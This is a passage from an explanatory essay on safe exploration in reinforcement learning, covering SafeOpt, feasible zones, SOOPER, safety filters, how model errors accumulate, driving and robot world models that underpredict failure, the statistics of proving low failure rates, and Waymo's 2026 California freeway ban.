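### SafeOpt and its successors

The walker's rule is essentially the one in SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. SafeOpt looks for the best setting of something, such as a medical treatment, without trying any setting that falls below a safety threshold. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every untried setting. Among the settings it can guarantee to be safe, it considers those that might be the best or might extend the safe region, and tests the one it is least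 certain about.

Later work removed some of its restrictions. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version that tunes drones without needing a Lipschitz constant, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a learner that moves from state to state. The learner collects data only inside a region of attraction, a set of states from which its policy brings the system back to rest. If a policy update shrinks this region, the learner can return to the previous policy. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced upside down.

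SafeOpt treats a setting as safe only if the worst value within a certain number of standard deviations of the best estimate is safe. Theoretical formulas give a number for which the safety guarantee holds, but older formulas often make the range so wide that the algorithm can't explore at all. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had instead used a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations.

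Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function, with a range of two standard deviations. It broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. The figure comes from a single function, so it is not a typical failure rate. But the conditions were fairly easy, because the researchers gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant, which a real user would rarely have. They point out that a user can't tune the number of standard deviations by trial and error, because the safety of the trials depends on it. They recommend a newer formula whose ranges are narrow enough to use.

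### Why the learner can't cross a gap

Suppose the ice is too thin between 1.25 m and 3 m from the bank but thick again after that. A walker who follows the rule will never get permission to stand at 4 m:

1. To guarantee that the ice at 4 m is safe, the walker needs a high enough measurement from some safe spot near the bank.
2. The thin ice at 2 m is closer to that spot. Any measurement high enough to guarantee the ice at 4 m would therefore guarantee the ice at 2 m as well.
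3. The ice at 2 m isn't safe, and if the walker's assumed limit is correct, the rule never guarantees unsafe ice.

SafeOpt can switch a machine directly from one setting to any other, but it can't show that the settings beyond the gap are safe.

On a real lake, the walker could go round the thin patch if safe ice connected the two sides. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that its learner ends up with a policy close to the best one in the part of the safe set connected to its starting point. The theorem does not cover the rest of the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) likewise defines the goal as the best option that the learner can safely reach from where it starts. A learner that meets this goal can still miss a much better option because it has no safe way to reach it.

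A map of the warm springs under the lake could get the walker across, because they might then know that the ice at 4 m is thick without measuring anything nearby. They could also start again from the other side.

### When it is already too late to brake

The walker on the lake can stop after each step, but many systems can't, so a state can be within the safety limits even though disaster is already certain. For example, a cart might be rolling towards the end of its track with 10 metres to go. It moves in one-second steps, and after each step it can change its speed by up to 2 metres per second (m/s).

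- At 4 m/s, it can keep its speed for one more second and then brake. It covers 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 m and stops just in time.
- At 5 m/s, it has to brake fully at once, which takes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 m. If it brakes half as hard in the first second, it needs 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 m and runs off the track.
- At 6 m/s, even full braking takes 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 m. The cart is still on the track, but nothing can save it.

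To stay safe, a learner therefore has to keep to a feasible zone, a set of states and actions from which it can stay within the safety limits for ever. The zone has to include actions as well as states because in a single state, such as moving at 5 m/s, some actions are safe and others are not.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define such a zone for a learner whose model is incomplete. Their uncertain model gives, for each state and action, a set of states that might follow. They require this set always to include the state that really does follow. A feasible zone then has to satisfy two conditions:

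1. Every state in the zone is within the safety limits.
2. Whichever possible outcome of an action in the zone occurs, the learner ends up in a state that also has an action in the zone.

The zone shrinks as the model becomes more uncertain. If it's unclear whether the cart's brakes take off 1 or 2 m/s each second, the learner has to plan for 1. With 10 m to go, the cart can then be moving at no more than 4 m/s, and at that speed it has to brake immediately (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 m).

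### Expanding the zone

The cart can test its brakes at low speed. If they slow it by 2 m/s, it can go faster next time and collect data at higher speeds. Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a method they call safe equilibrium exploration, which alternates between two steps.

The computer first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model. It starts by marking every state that breaks a safety limit. It then marks every action that might lead to a marked state, and every state whose actions are all marked, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states and their unmarked actions form the zone.

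The second step is to remove as many possible outcomes from the model as the data allow. The learner tries every action inside the zone and records what happens, so only the true outcome remains for each. Outside the zone, it relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the outcomes of similar actions in similar states can differ. Suppose the constant is 1.73 and a tested action leads to position 5. An untested action one unit away must then lead to a position within 1.73 of 5. If positions are whole numbers and the model had allowed anything from 2 to 8, only 4, 5 and 6 remain.

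Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can't expand without an assumption of this sort:

1. The learner has already found the largest feasible zone under its current model.
2. For the zone to expand, a new model must rule out some outcome of an action outside it. Ruling out more outcomes inside the zone would not help, because all of those were acceptable already.
3. The learner can collect data only inside the zone.
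4. The learner therefore needs an assumption that lets data from inside the zone rule out outcomes outside it.

Earlier researchers had usually assumed continuity without proving that they needed to. The proof's conclusion is much the same as that of the two-worlds argument. Yang and colleagues describe the necessary assumption as "some form of continuity", but other assumptions that link what the learner has tried to what it hasn't would also work. For example, a cart that assumes its brakes are equally strong at every speed can learn about high speeds from low ones without assuming any limit on rates of change.

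In each round, the zone and the model's certainty each grow or stay the same. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the process must eventually reach an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as certain as data from the zone can make it. This final zone may be smaller than the one a learner with perfect knowledge could use. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration should aim for this equilibrium, because once there the learner can't safely find out anything more without a new assumption.

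### How well it works

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, with no safety violations. For a system that behaves like the cart, the zone stopped expanding after 8 rounds and covered everything a learner with perfect knowledge could have used. For a simple vehicle steering around an obstacle, the zone stopped expanding after 10 rounds and covered 96%. For a pendulum, it stopped after 14 rounds and covered only 52%.

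They give two possible reasons for the pendulum result. The equilibrium might be that small, or their program might have stopped short of it. Removing every outcome that the data rule out is equivalent to a famously difficult problem in computer science, so they used a quicker test that never discards a true outcome but keeps some that the data rule out.

The results for the cart-like system depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. Its true value was 1.73.

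| Assumed limit | Rounds before stopping | Share of the largest possible zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

On the ice, assuming too high a limit only slowed the walker down, because they could always take a shorter step. On the grid, the smallest step was one square, so exploration stopped once the rule forbade a step of that size. The sudden drop at 2.00 is probably also an effect of the grid, since neighbouring states can have outcomes exactly two squares apart only if the limit is at least 2.

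The starting knowledge mattered just as much. The researchers gave the learner an exact model of a small area around the cart's resting position. When they made this area smaller, the final zone covered less than 1% of the possible maximum. They also built the rest of the initial model by drawing a circle around each true outcome, which required knowing the truth. (They did not give the simple vehicle an exactly known area, so that test was less artificial in this respect.)

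In practice, somebody has to choose the limit without knowing its true value. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a limit safe enough for the worst case is typically too large to let the safe region expand. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the results are reasonable, using recorded data as a guide. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating the limit from data when safety is critical, because the learner must first collect that data safely. A learner that lowers the estimate gradually also can't use the growth of the safe region to decide when to stop. The region expands when the estimate becomes reasonable, but also when it becomes too low.

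### Starting from a cautious policy

A complicated robot has too many states for a computer to mark each one as safe or unsafe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that doesn't need to map the safe region. It starts with a policy that performs poorly but is cautious enough to be safe, such as driving slowly and giving obstacles plenty of room. It also learns a model of the world, made up of several neural networks that each predict what will happen next. The model is uncertain where their predictions differ.

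SOOPER measures safety with a cost, which might be 1 for every collision, and has a budget for the total cost of each attempt. Before each action, it calculates (leaving out a discount for later costs):

projected cost = cost so far + predicted cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy + a penalty for the model's uncertainty

If the projected cost is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 4. After the action it is considering, the cautious policy would be likely to add another 3, and the penalty for uncertainty is 2. The total is 9, so the learner takes the action. Later, it has used 5 and is in an unfamiliar situation, where the penalty rises to 4. With another 3 for the cautious policy, the total would be 12, so the cautious policy takes over.

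Like the simulated Mars rover, the learner must always be able to retreat. The penalty adds up over every predicted step, which matters because a model's errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

The learner practises new behaviour inside its own model, where crashing does no harm. A practice run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over in reality, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This gives it a reason to find behaviour that earns more without triggering the switch. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect data that will let it use the cautious policy less.

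Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the total regret, measured against the best policy that keeps to the same budget, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods often guaranteed only that the final policy would be good, so the learner could perform terribly during training.

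Both guarantees require the world to be fairly smooth and its true behaviour to stay within the range the model allows. The cautious policy must also be safe in every world that is possible under the initial model, so somebody has to solve a version of the safety problem before learning begins.

The budget limits only the expected cost, which is a more serious weakness when errors are fatal. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the learner can crash in one attempt out of ten and stay within the budget. The method also assumes that someone resets the learner after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

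SOOPER was tested against three other algorithms on five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one where the cautious policy had trained. It stayed within its budget on all five, and on each it performed about as well as, or better than, every other algorithm that stayed within budget.

Another simulated experiment tested what the cautious policy contributes. The learner had to steer to a target half the size of the one the cautious policy had trained on. When a simple emergency brake replaced the cautious policy, learning was safe but slower. Learners that had to develop their main policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes with either backup. So prior knowledge also helps a learner by directing it towards actions worth trying.

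### Safety filters

SOOPER's switch is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action before the learner carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. If the cart has 10 m left and is moving at 4 m/s when the learner chooses to speed up, a filter could make the cart hold its speed instead, which is the smallest change that keeps it in the feasible zone. Other filters hand control to a backup policy.

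The learner's own policy can be unsafe or half-trained, because only the filter has to be right about safety. But the filter's usefulness depends on how well it defines what is safe. Yang and colleagues note that most filters rely on hand-designed rules, which are usually so strict that the learner can explore very little. A filter with fixed rules also doesn't expand the safe region as the learner gains experience.

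*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a filter from examples and tested it on a real robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector. The arm had to avoid certain parts of a computer's motherboard and not press too hard. Ten times a second, the filter estimates the risk that the next action will lead the arm to break either rule, and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or the evidence too weak, a recovery policy moves the arm somewhere safer before learning continues. The recovery policy learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures.

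Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and how often the trained robot succeeded.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 56 | 71% |
| A fixed penalty for unsafe events, no filter | 37 | 70% |
| An earlier type of filter, checking risk only | 35 | 68% |
| The new filter, checking risk only | 32 | 66% |
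| The new filter, checking risk and evidence | 15 | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the filter also intervenes when it has too little evidence, and this change halved the number of unsafe events. The filter estimates risk from past data, so its estimate can be low just because the robot has never been in a similar situation.

Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable for a USB plug, but not for an error that destroys the robot. Shithil and Liu state that their method can't guarantee zero violations. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the filter's predictor detected 57% of the unsafe runs, compared with 82% under familiar conditions. The predictor also learned to recognize failure from recorded failures, so the robot had to be allowed to fail first.

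### Results on other real robots

Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The algorithm sent commands 60 times a second, and the car's responses and position measurements were delayed. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout training.

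Vignola and colleagues applied a different way of handling uncertainty to a similar car. Their learner samples several possible models of the world and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. For example, suppose five models predict that the car will clear a tyre by 30, 25, 20, 15 and −5 cm. The average clearance is 17 cm, but the learner rejects the policy because the car hits the tyre in one model.

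In two simulated tasks, a learner that checked only the average prediction broke the safety limit, while one that checked every model did not. The researchers also ran each version three times on the real car, which lost more energy in collisions during training when the learner checked only the average. The safety limit applied to this energy, so a light bump did not necessarily break it. The theory may require a very large number of models to guarantee safety, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

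Their learner also has a clear point at which to stop exploring. In each episode, it must choose a policy that passes through states where the model is uncertain enough for the learner to learn something. Once no safe policy does, it uses the best policy it has found. This resembles the equilibrium that Yang and colleagues describe.

Other recent work uses simpler safeguards. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a robot safe with geometric rules about where it may move, and has it replay part of a successful demonstration when it gets stuck. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals more directly with irreversible errors, such as a ground robot tipping over, getting stuck or setting off a landmine. In the simulated tests where the ground was divided into separate cells, the robot consistently reached its goal without a safety violation, while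 the comparison method often failed. The paper also includes hardware tests.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls for a simulated four-legged robot but leaves reducing falls on a real one for future work. Its method also relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can itself fail.

These experiments show that robots can learn on real hardware with far fewer harmful errors than unrestricted trial and error would cause. They are weaker evidence about fatal errors, because the race car could survive hitting a tyre and a few repetitions cannot show that a fatal error would be rare enough.

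### Where the starting knowledge comes from

All of these methods depend on knowledge that the learner has before it starts. This can come from several places:

- **Physics.** Engineers often know the equations that govern a machine but not the exact values of quantities such as its mass or friction. Yang and colleagues suggest giving each quantity a reasonable range and treating every combination within those ranges as possible.
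- **Simulators.** A learner can crash as often as it likes in a simulator and take a cautious policy into the real world. To rely on that policy, it needs a limit on how much the simulator and reality differ.
- **Recorded data.** Vignola and colleagues prepared their race car with recordings of real drives. This tells the learner most about situations that resemble the recordings.
- **Demonstrations.** Shithil and Liu's robot started with 50 successful demonstrations of its task, in addition to the 200 that showed how to recover.
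- **Rules written by people.** These include areas that a robot must not enter and limits on how hard it may press.

A person whom the learner can ask for help along the way is another source.

These sources often depend on one another. In a further experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the race car's cautious policy on about ten minutes of recorded real driving. Recording that driving safely required a policy that was already safe, so they used the one from the simulator, which people had built from the physics of cars.

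## How accurate the predictive model must be

Every method of safe exploration relies on a predictive model that is accurate enough, or whose stated uncertainty is wide enough to cover its errors. No single accuracy percentage is enough for every task, because the accuracy required depends on how many steps the learner takes, how much harm a failure would do, and whether the model's errors concern the danger. A model that misses a danger once in a thousand steps may be adequate for a ten-step errand but not for a year of driving. Getting the colour of every building wrong may not matter for either task.

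### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a walker's model gives a 1% chance of slipping on the next step, and the true chance is 3%. The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event, which here is 2%. Let e be the largest such distance in any situation the learner might meet, and let a violation be any breach of the safety limits. Over H steps,

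difference between the predicted and the true chance of a violation ≤ H × e

The proof compares two runs that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the real world and one in the model.

1. While both runs are in the same state, their forecasts for the next state agree except for a share of probability no larger than e. We can therefore match up the random draws so that the runs separate on that step with a probability of at most e.
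2. The chance that they separate at some point in H steps is at most e + e + … + e, or H × e.
3. If they never separate, either both contain a violation or neither does. The two chances of a violation can therefore differ by no more than the chance of separating.

If a learner can accept an extra risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, e must be no larger than 0.01/1,000, which is 0.00001. The acceptable risk depends in turn on the cost of failure. If a failure costs C points and the learner can afford an expected extra loss of B points, the condition becomes

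e ≤ B / (C × H)

Consider a delivery robot that takes 20 steps a trip, with a penalty of 1,000 points if it is lost. To keep the average penalty to 1 point a trip or less, e must be at most 0.00005. If the penalty is a million points, e must be at most 0.00000005.

H × e is a worst-case bound, and a model can come close to reaching it. If the model predicts no danger at all and the real chance of a fatal fall is 0.00001 at every step, the true risk over 1,000 steps is 0.995%, just under the bound of 1%. A much tighter bound would require knowing more about the model's errors.

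Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a similar result for rewards, which researchers call the simulation lemma. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

error in the predicted total reward ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × average total variation distance

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100 points, and an average distance of 0.001 allows an error of up to 19.8 points. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice in the formula because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to diverge from reality and leaves more reward at stake once it has. The horizon H appears only once in the bound on violations because a fatal fall can happen only once.

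The average in the lemma covers only the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model, so model errors elsewhere don't matter. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the exact worst case and shows that the original lemma is the best linear approximation to it for small model errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict accurately, because better analysis can add little.

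### Errors that grow

An error in the estimate of the current state can also grow by itself, as a small tilt does in a falling stick. If the error grows by 10% a step, after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size (1.1⁵⁰).

| Steps ahead | Error, starting from 1 mm |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 mm |
| 10 | 2.6 mm |
| 20 | 6.7 mm |
| 50 | 117 mm |
| 100 | 13.8 m |

A more accurate first measurement helps little. Halving the initial error lets the learner predict only about seven steps further ahead with the same final accuracy, and making it ten times smaller lets it predict 24 steps further. The model also usually adds new errors. If it adds another millimetre at every step, the error after 50 steps is about 1.3 m.

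The usual remedy is replanning, in which the learner carries out only the first few steps of a plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. If it observes its position every five steps, to within 1 mm, the error never exceeds 8 mm, even with the extra millimetre at each step. Trout seem to do something similar when they chase prey.

But replanning can't shorten the horizon indefinitely. The cart on its track needs three seconds to stop from 6 metres per second. However often it replans, its model has to be right about the next three seconds, because the cart can't avoid a danger it detects less than three seconds ahead. A new observation can correct the forecast but can't undo a walker's fall through the ice, so H in the earlier bound still covers every step at which the model might miss a danger.

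### Vague forecasts and overconfident ones

A model is calibrated if its stated ranges contain the true outcome as often as they should, so a 95% range contains it 95% of the time. Such a model can be quite inaccurate and still keep a learner safe. Suppose two cars each have a model that predicts stopping distance. Both models predict 30 m, and both cars leave enough room for the longest distance in their model's 95% range.

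| Model | Typical error (standard deviation) | Stated 95% range | Room left | Chance of failing to stop in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague but calibrated | 10 m | 10 to 50 m | 50 m | 2% |
| Precise but overconfident | 5 m | 28 to 32 m | 32 m | 34% |

The second model is twice as accurate, yet the car that uses it is about 15 times as likely to hit something. If the model correctly stated the range as 20 to 40 m, the car would leave 40 m and run the same 2% risk as the other car, while wasting 10 m less. Greater accuracy is therefore useful mainly because it lets a learner do more. Similarly, the extra force people use to grip an object protects against slips only if they correctly judge how much the load varies.

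A feasible zone shrinks as the model becomes more uncertain. If a car's stopping distance could be anything up to a kilometre, the safest choice is not to drive it.

Calibration can also fail to help if it holds only on average. Suppose a model predicts a 1% chance of an accident every morning. On 98% of mornings the roads are dry and the true risk is zero, and on the other 2% they are icy and the true risk is 50%. Accidents happen on 1% of all mornings, as the model predicts, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the driver can't use it to decide when to stay at home, because its forecast is the same every morning. To help with that decision, the forecasts have to be right for icy mornings considered separately.

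### Which errors change the decision

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. The paper is about AI agents, but the point also applies to the walker who should turn back from the ice if the risk of falling through is above about 4%. If the model predicts a 30% risk when the true risk is 60%, it is off by 30 percentage points, but the walker still rightly turns back. A prediction of 3% when the true risk is 5% is off by only 2 points, but it leads the walker to cross when they shouldn't.

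Driving is a more worrying example. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path for the car, and generates a video of what would happen next. These models learn mostly from recordings that end safely, because crashes are rare and the drivers usually braked or swerved in time. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how this affects the models in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026).

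Researchers tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in a collision. They gave each model an image from about half a second before the impact, along with the path the car actually took. Vista's video contained a collision in 9 of the scenes and GEM's in 12. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, either the simulated car left the path it was supposed to follow, or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In one Vista video, a van crossing in front of the car vanished.

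The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly even mix of routine driving and real accident videos. It predicted the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. The test scenes came from the same collection as the training accidents, which probably helped, but not from the same videos. On 50 similar clips in which nothing went wrong, the new model predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On another set of routine driving, no model had a false alarm rate above 1%.

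These results show why average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose one traffic scene in 10,000 is about to end in a crash, and the false alarm rates from the 50 clips hold for traffic in general. Vista would be right about 98% of scenes and the new model about 92%, even though Vista would miss nine crashes out of ten. In 10,000 scenes, the new model would raise about 600 more false alarms and predict 0.77 more crashes. It is therefore the better choice if a crash is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely if a false alarm means braking unnecessarily and a crash can kill someone.

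The difference also affects decisions. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials, and had each model choose whether to drive on or brake at various moments in the recordings. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista chose correctly every time and the new model did so 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model chose to brake every time and Vista only 30% of the time.

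### Learning to predict failure

Models of robot arms have a similar bias. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which a robot was supposed to fail to lift a milk carton. The model's video looked excellent but showed the robot lifting it.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often predictive models rate failures as successes. The researchers altered a robot's actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening its grip or making it let go too early, then replayed each altered version to see whether it failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a model trained only on the standard data rated about 80% of 484 actual failures as successes. Versions also trained on altered replays rated between 30% and 43% of them as successes.

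Retraining can make a model predict success less often without making it any better at distinguishing success from failure. On a different set of tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. A robot that acted only when the model predicted success would reject almost every action, including those that would have worked. Even on the tasks where retraining helped, the share of successes that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

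The kind of failures the model learns from also matters. Xu and colleagues compared altered replays with the same number of failures that a robot policy had produced by itself. The replays made the model much better at separating success from failure. The average gap between its ratings of the two was 0.124 with the replays and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. This is probably because the replays show what happens when a robot does something different in the same situation, and the model needs that comparison to learn which action caused the failure.

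This is a problem for the argument about irreversible errors. The learner needs a model to avoid failing, but the models became good at predicting failure only after training on failures. The driving researchers trained their model on other people's accidents, and a robot arm can drop a cup without much harm, but neither solution works for an accident that has never happened to anyone.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, improved their predictive model without collecting new real failures. They gave the model altered actions and had people mark anything physically impossible in the resulting videos, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it. After further training on these judgements, the share of test videos with faulty interactions between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%. The reviewers supplied knowledge of physics that the recordings lacked. However, a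 physically possible video can still show the wrong outcome.

### How well learned simulators predict reality

If a learned model is accurate enough, engineers can use it as a simulator to test a robot's policy before the robot touches anything. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image as if it were real.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's Veo video generator to evaluate robot policies, and compares its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. For the best policy, it also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than a new background, which would cause more than clutter on the table.

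The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. This may be the most valuable use of a simulator for a learner that must avoid such errors, because one correct prediction of a disaster is enough to prompt a change.

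Newer simulators run for longer. A video model usually learns to continue real images, but in use it has to continue its own slightly faulty ones, and the faults build up over long predictions. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also training the model on its own imperfect output. *ProWorld* (2026) adds feedback about the positions of the robot's joints and includes failures in the training data.

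| Work | Length of a run | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 seconds | One policy under different scene changes | 0.86 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 30 seconds | Eight policies | 0.989 |
| *ProWorld* | Often over 30 seconds | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |

A correlation of 1 means the predicted and real results lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlations in the table are high, but each is based on few points. Two other simulators had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67 on the same 12 combinations as *ProWorld*, so learned simulators vary a lot in quality.

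But correlation is a poor guide to safety. If three policies really fail 2%, 4% and 8% of the time and a simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 4%, the correlation is a perfect 1. An engineer could use the simulator to choose the best policy but not to decide whether it is safe enough to use. The line that best fits the *ProWorld* results is

predicted success rate = 0.82 × real success rate + 10.5%

so the simulator would give a policy that always fails a success rate of about 10%. Without failures in the training data, it would be 18%. The Veo simulator has the opposite bias, and its predicted success rates were too low.

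*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could predict how robot policies fail, at what stage of the task, and under what conditions success turns into failure. The last test used pairs of nearly identical scenes where a small change, such as moving a basket, sharply reduced a policy's actual success rate, as measured in a conventional physics simulator. On one set of tasks, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated this drop. This is a serious weakness if the learner is exploring near a safety limit, because it needs to know exactly where safe conditions end, and these predictions make that boundary less clear.

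Some of the best evidence on what a learner can achieve with an imperfect model comes from Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside its own world model. To test the model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding in a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the next best model. In 1,000 hour-long sessions of the real game, the trained agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time.

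An experienced human player typically needs 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft, but Dreamer 4's model stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds. Dreamer 4 could still use the model for such a long task, partly because it also learned to estimate how much reward would follow after a simulated run ended. In the real game, it received a new image at every step. It was the first agent to get diamonds without practicing in the game, and a robot that could not risk errors would need to learn in the same way. A success rate of 0.7% would be too low for that robot, but getting a diamond requires completing many tasks in sequence.

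### What it costs to prove a low risk

Running a system many times without a failure is the most direct way to show that it rarely fails. As before, the chance of surviving n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, we look for the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. One failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%, and getting back to 0.3% would take nearly 600 more trials without another failure.

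A simulator can run a million trials overnight, and if none of them fails, the failure rate in the simulator is probably below 3 in a million. But if that rate could differ from the real one by one percentage point, the real rate could still be slightly over 1%. Showing that the simulator is more accurate than that about rare failures requires comparing it with a large number of real trials.

Driverless cars are a well-known example of this difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American road death rate, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule above, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about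 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into use.

A decade later, the driverless taxi company Waymo was publishing comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had in 2016, but it covers injuries, which are far more common than deaths and so take far fewer miles to measure. Waymo would still need hundreds of millions of miles to show the same for deaths.

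On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

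The good overall record is consistent with the ban, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be wrong about one unusual situation, and closed freeway lanes account for a tiny share of all miles. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a record without collisions supports a conclusion only about the system version, environment and conditions tested. The rule of 3/n also assumes independent trials, but cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure.

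Waymo said none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. The department therefore acted on errors that had not yet caused harm, which are much more common than crashes and reveal a problem sooner. This makes proof easier, but it requires predicting how often a car that enters a closed lane would eventually hit someone.

### Whether a capable agent must have a model

Some AI systems learn only a policy, without a separate component that predicts what will happen. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if such a system can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains a model of its world.

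Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent can have any training history and any internal design.

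In the proof, we give the agent carefully chosen goals and observe what it does first. Suppose a walker can get up after slipping, and we want to know how likely a slip is on a certain step.

1. We offer the walker a choice between two goals. Both involve returning to the same spot and taking the step 100 times. One requires at most k slips in total, and the other requires more than k. The walker's first action shows which goal they have chosen.
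2. If k is 0, a walker who knows that slips are fairly common will choose "more than k". If k is 99, they will choose "at most k".
3. We repeat the offer with different values of k until we find where the choice changes. If it changes at about 30, the policy contains the information that the chance of slipping is about 30%.

If we do this for every state and action, we get a complete model of the world. For a true probability P, the error is at most

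√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

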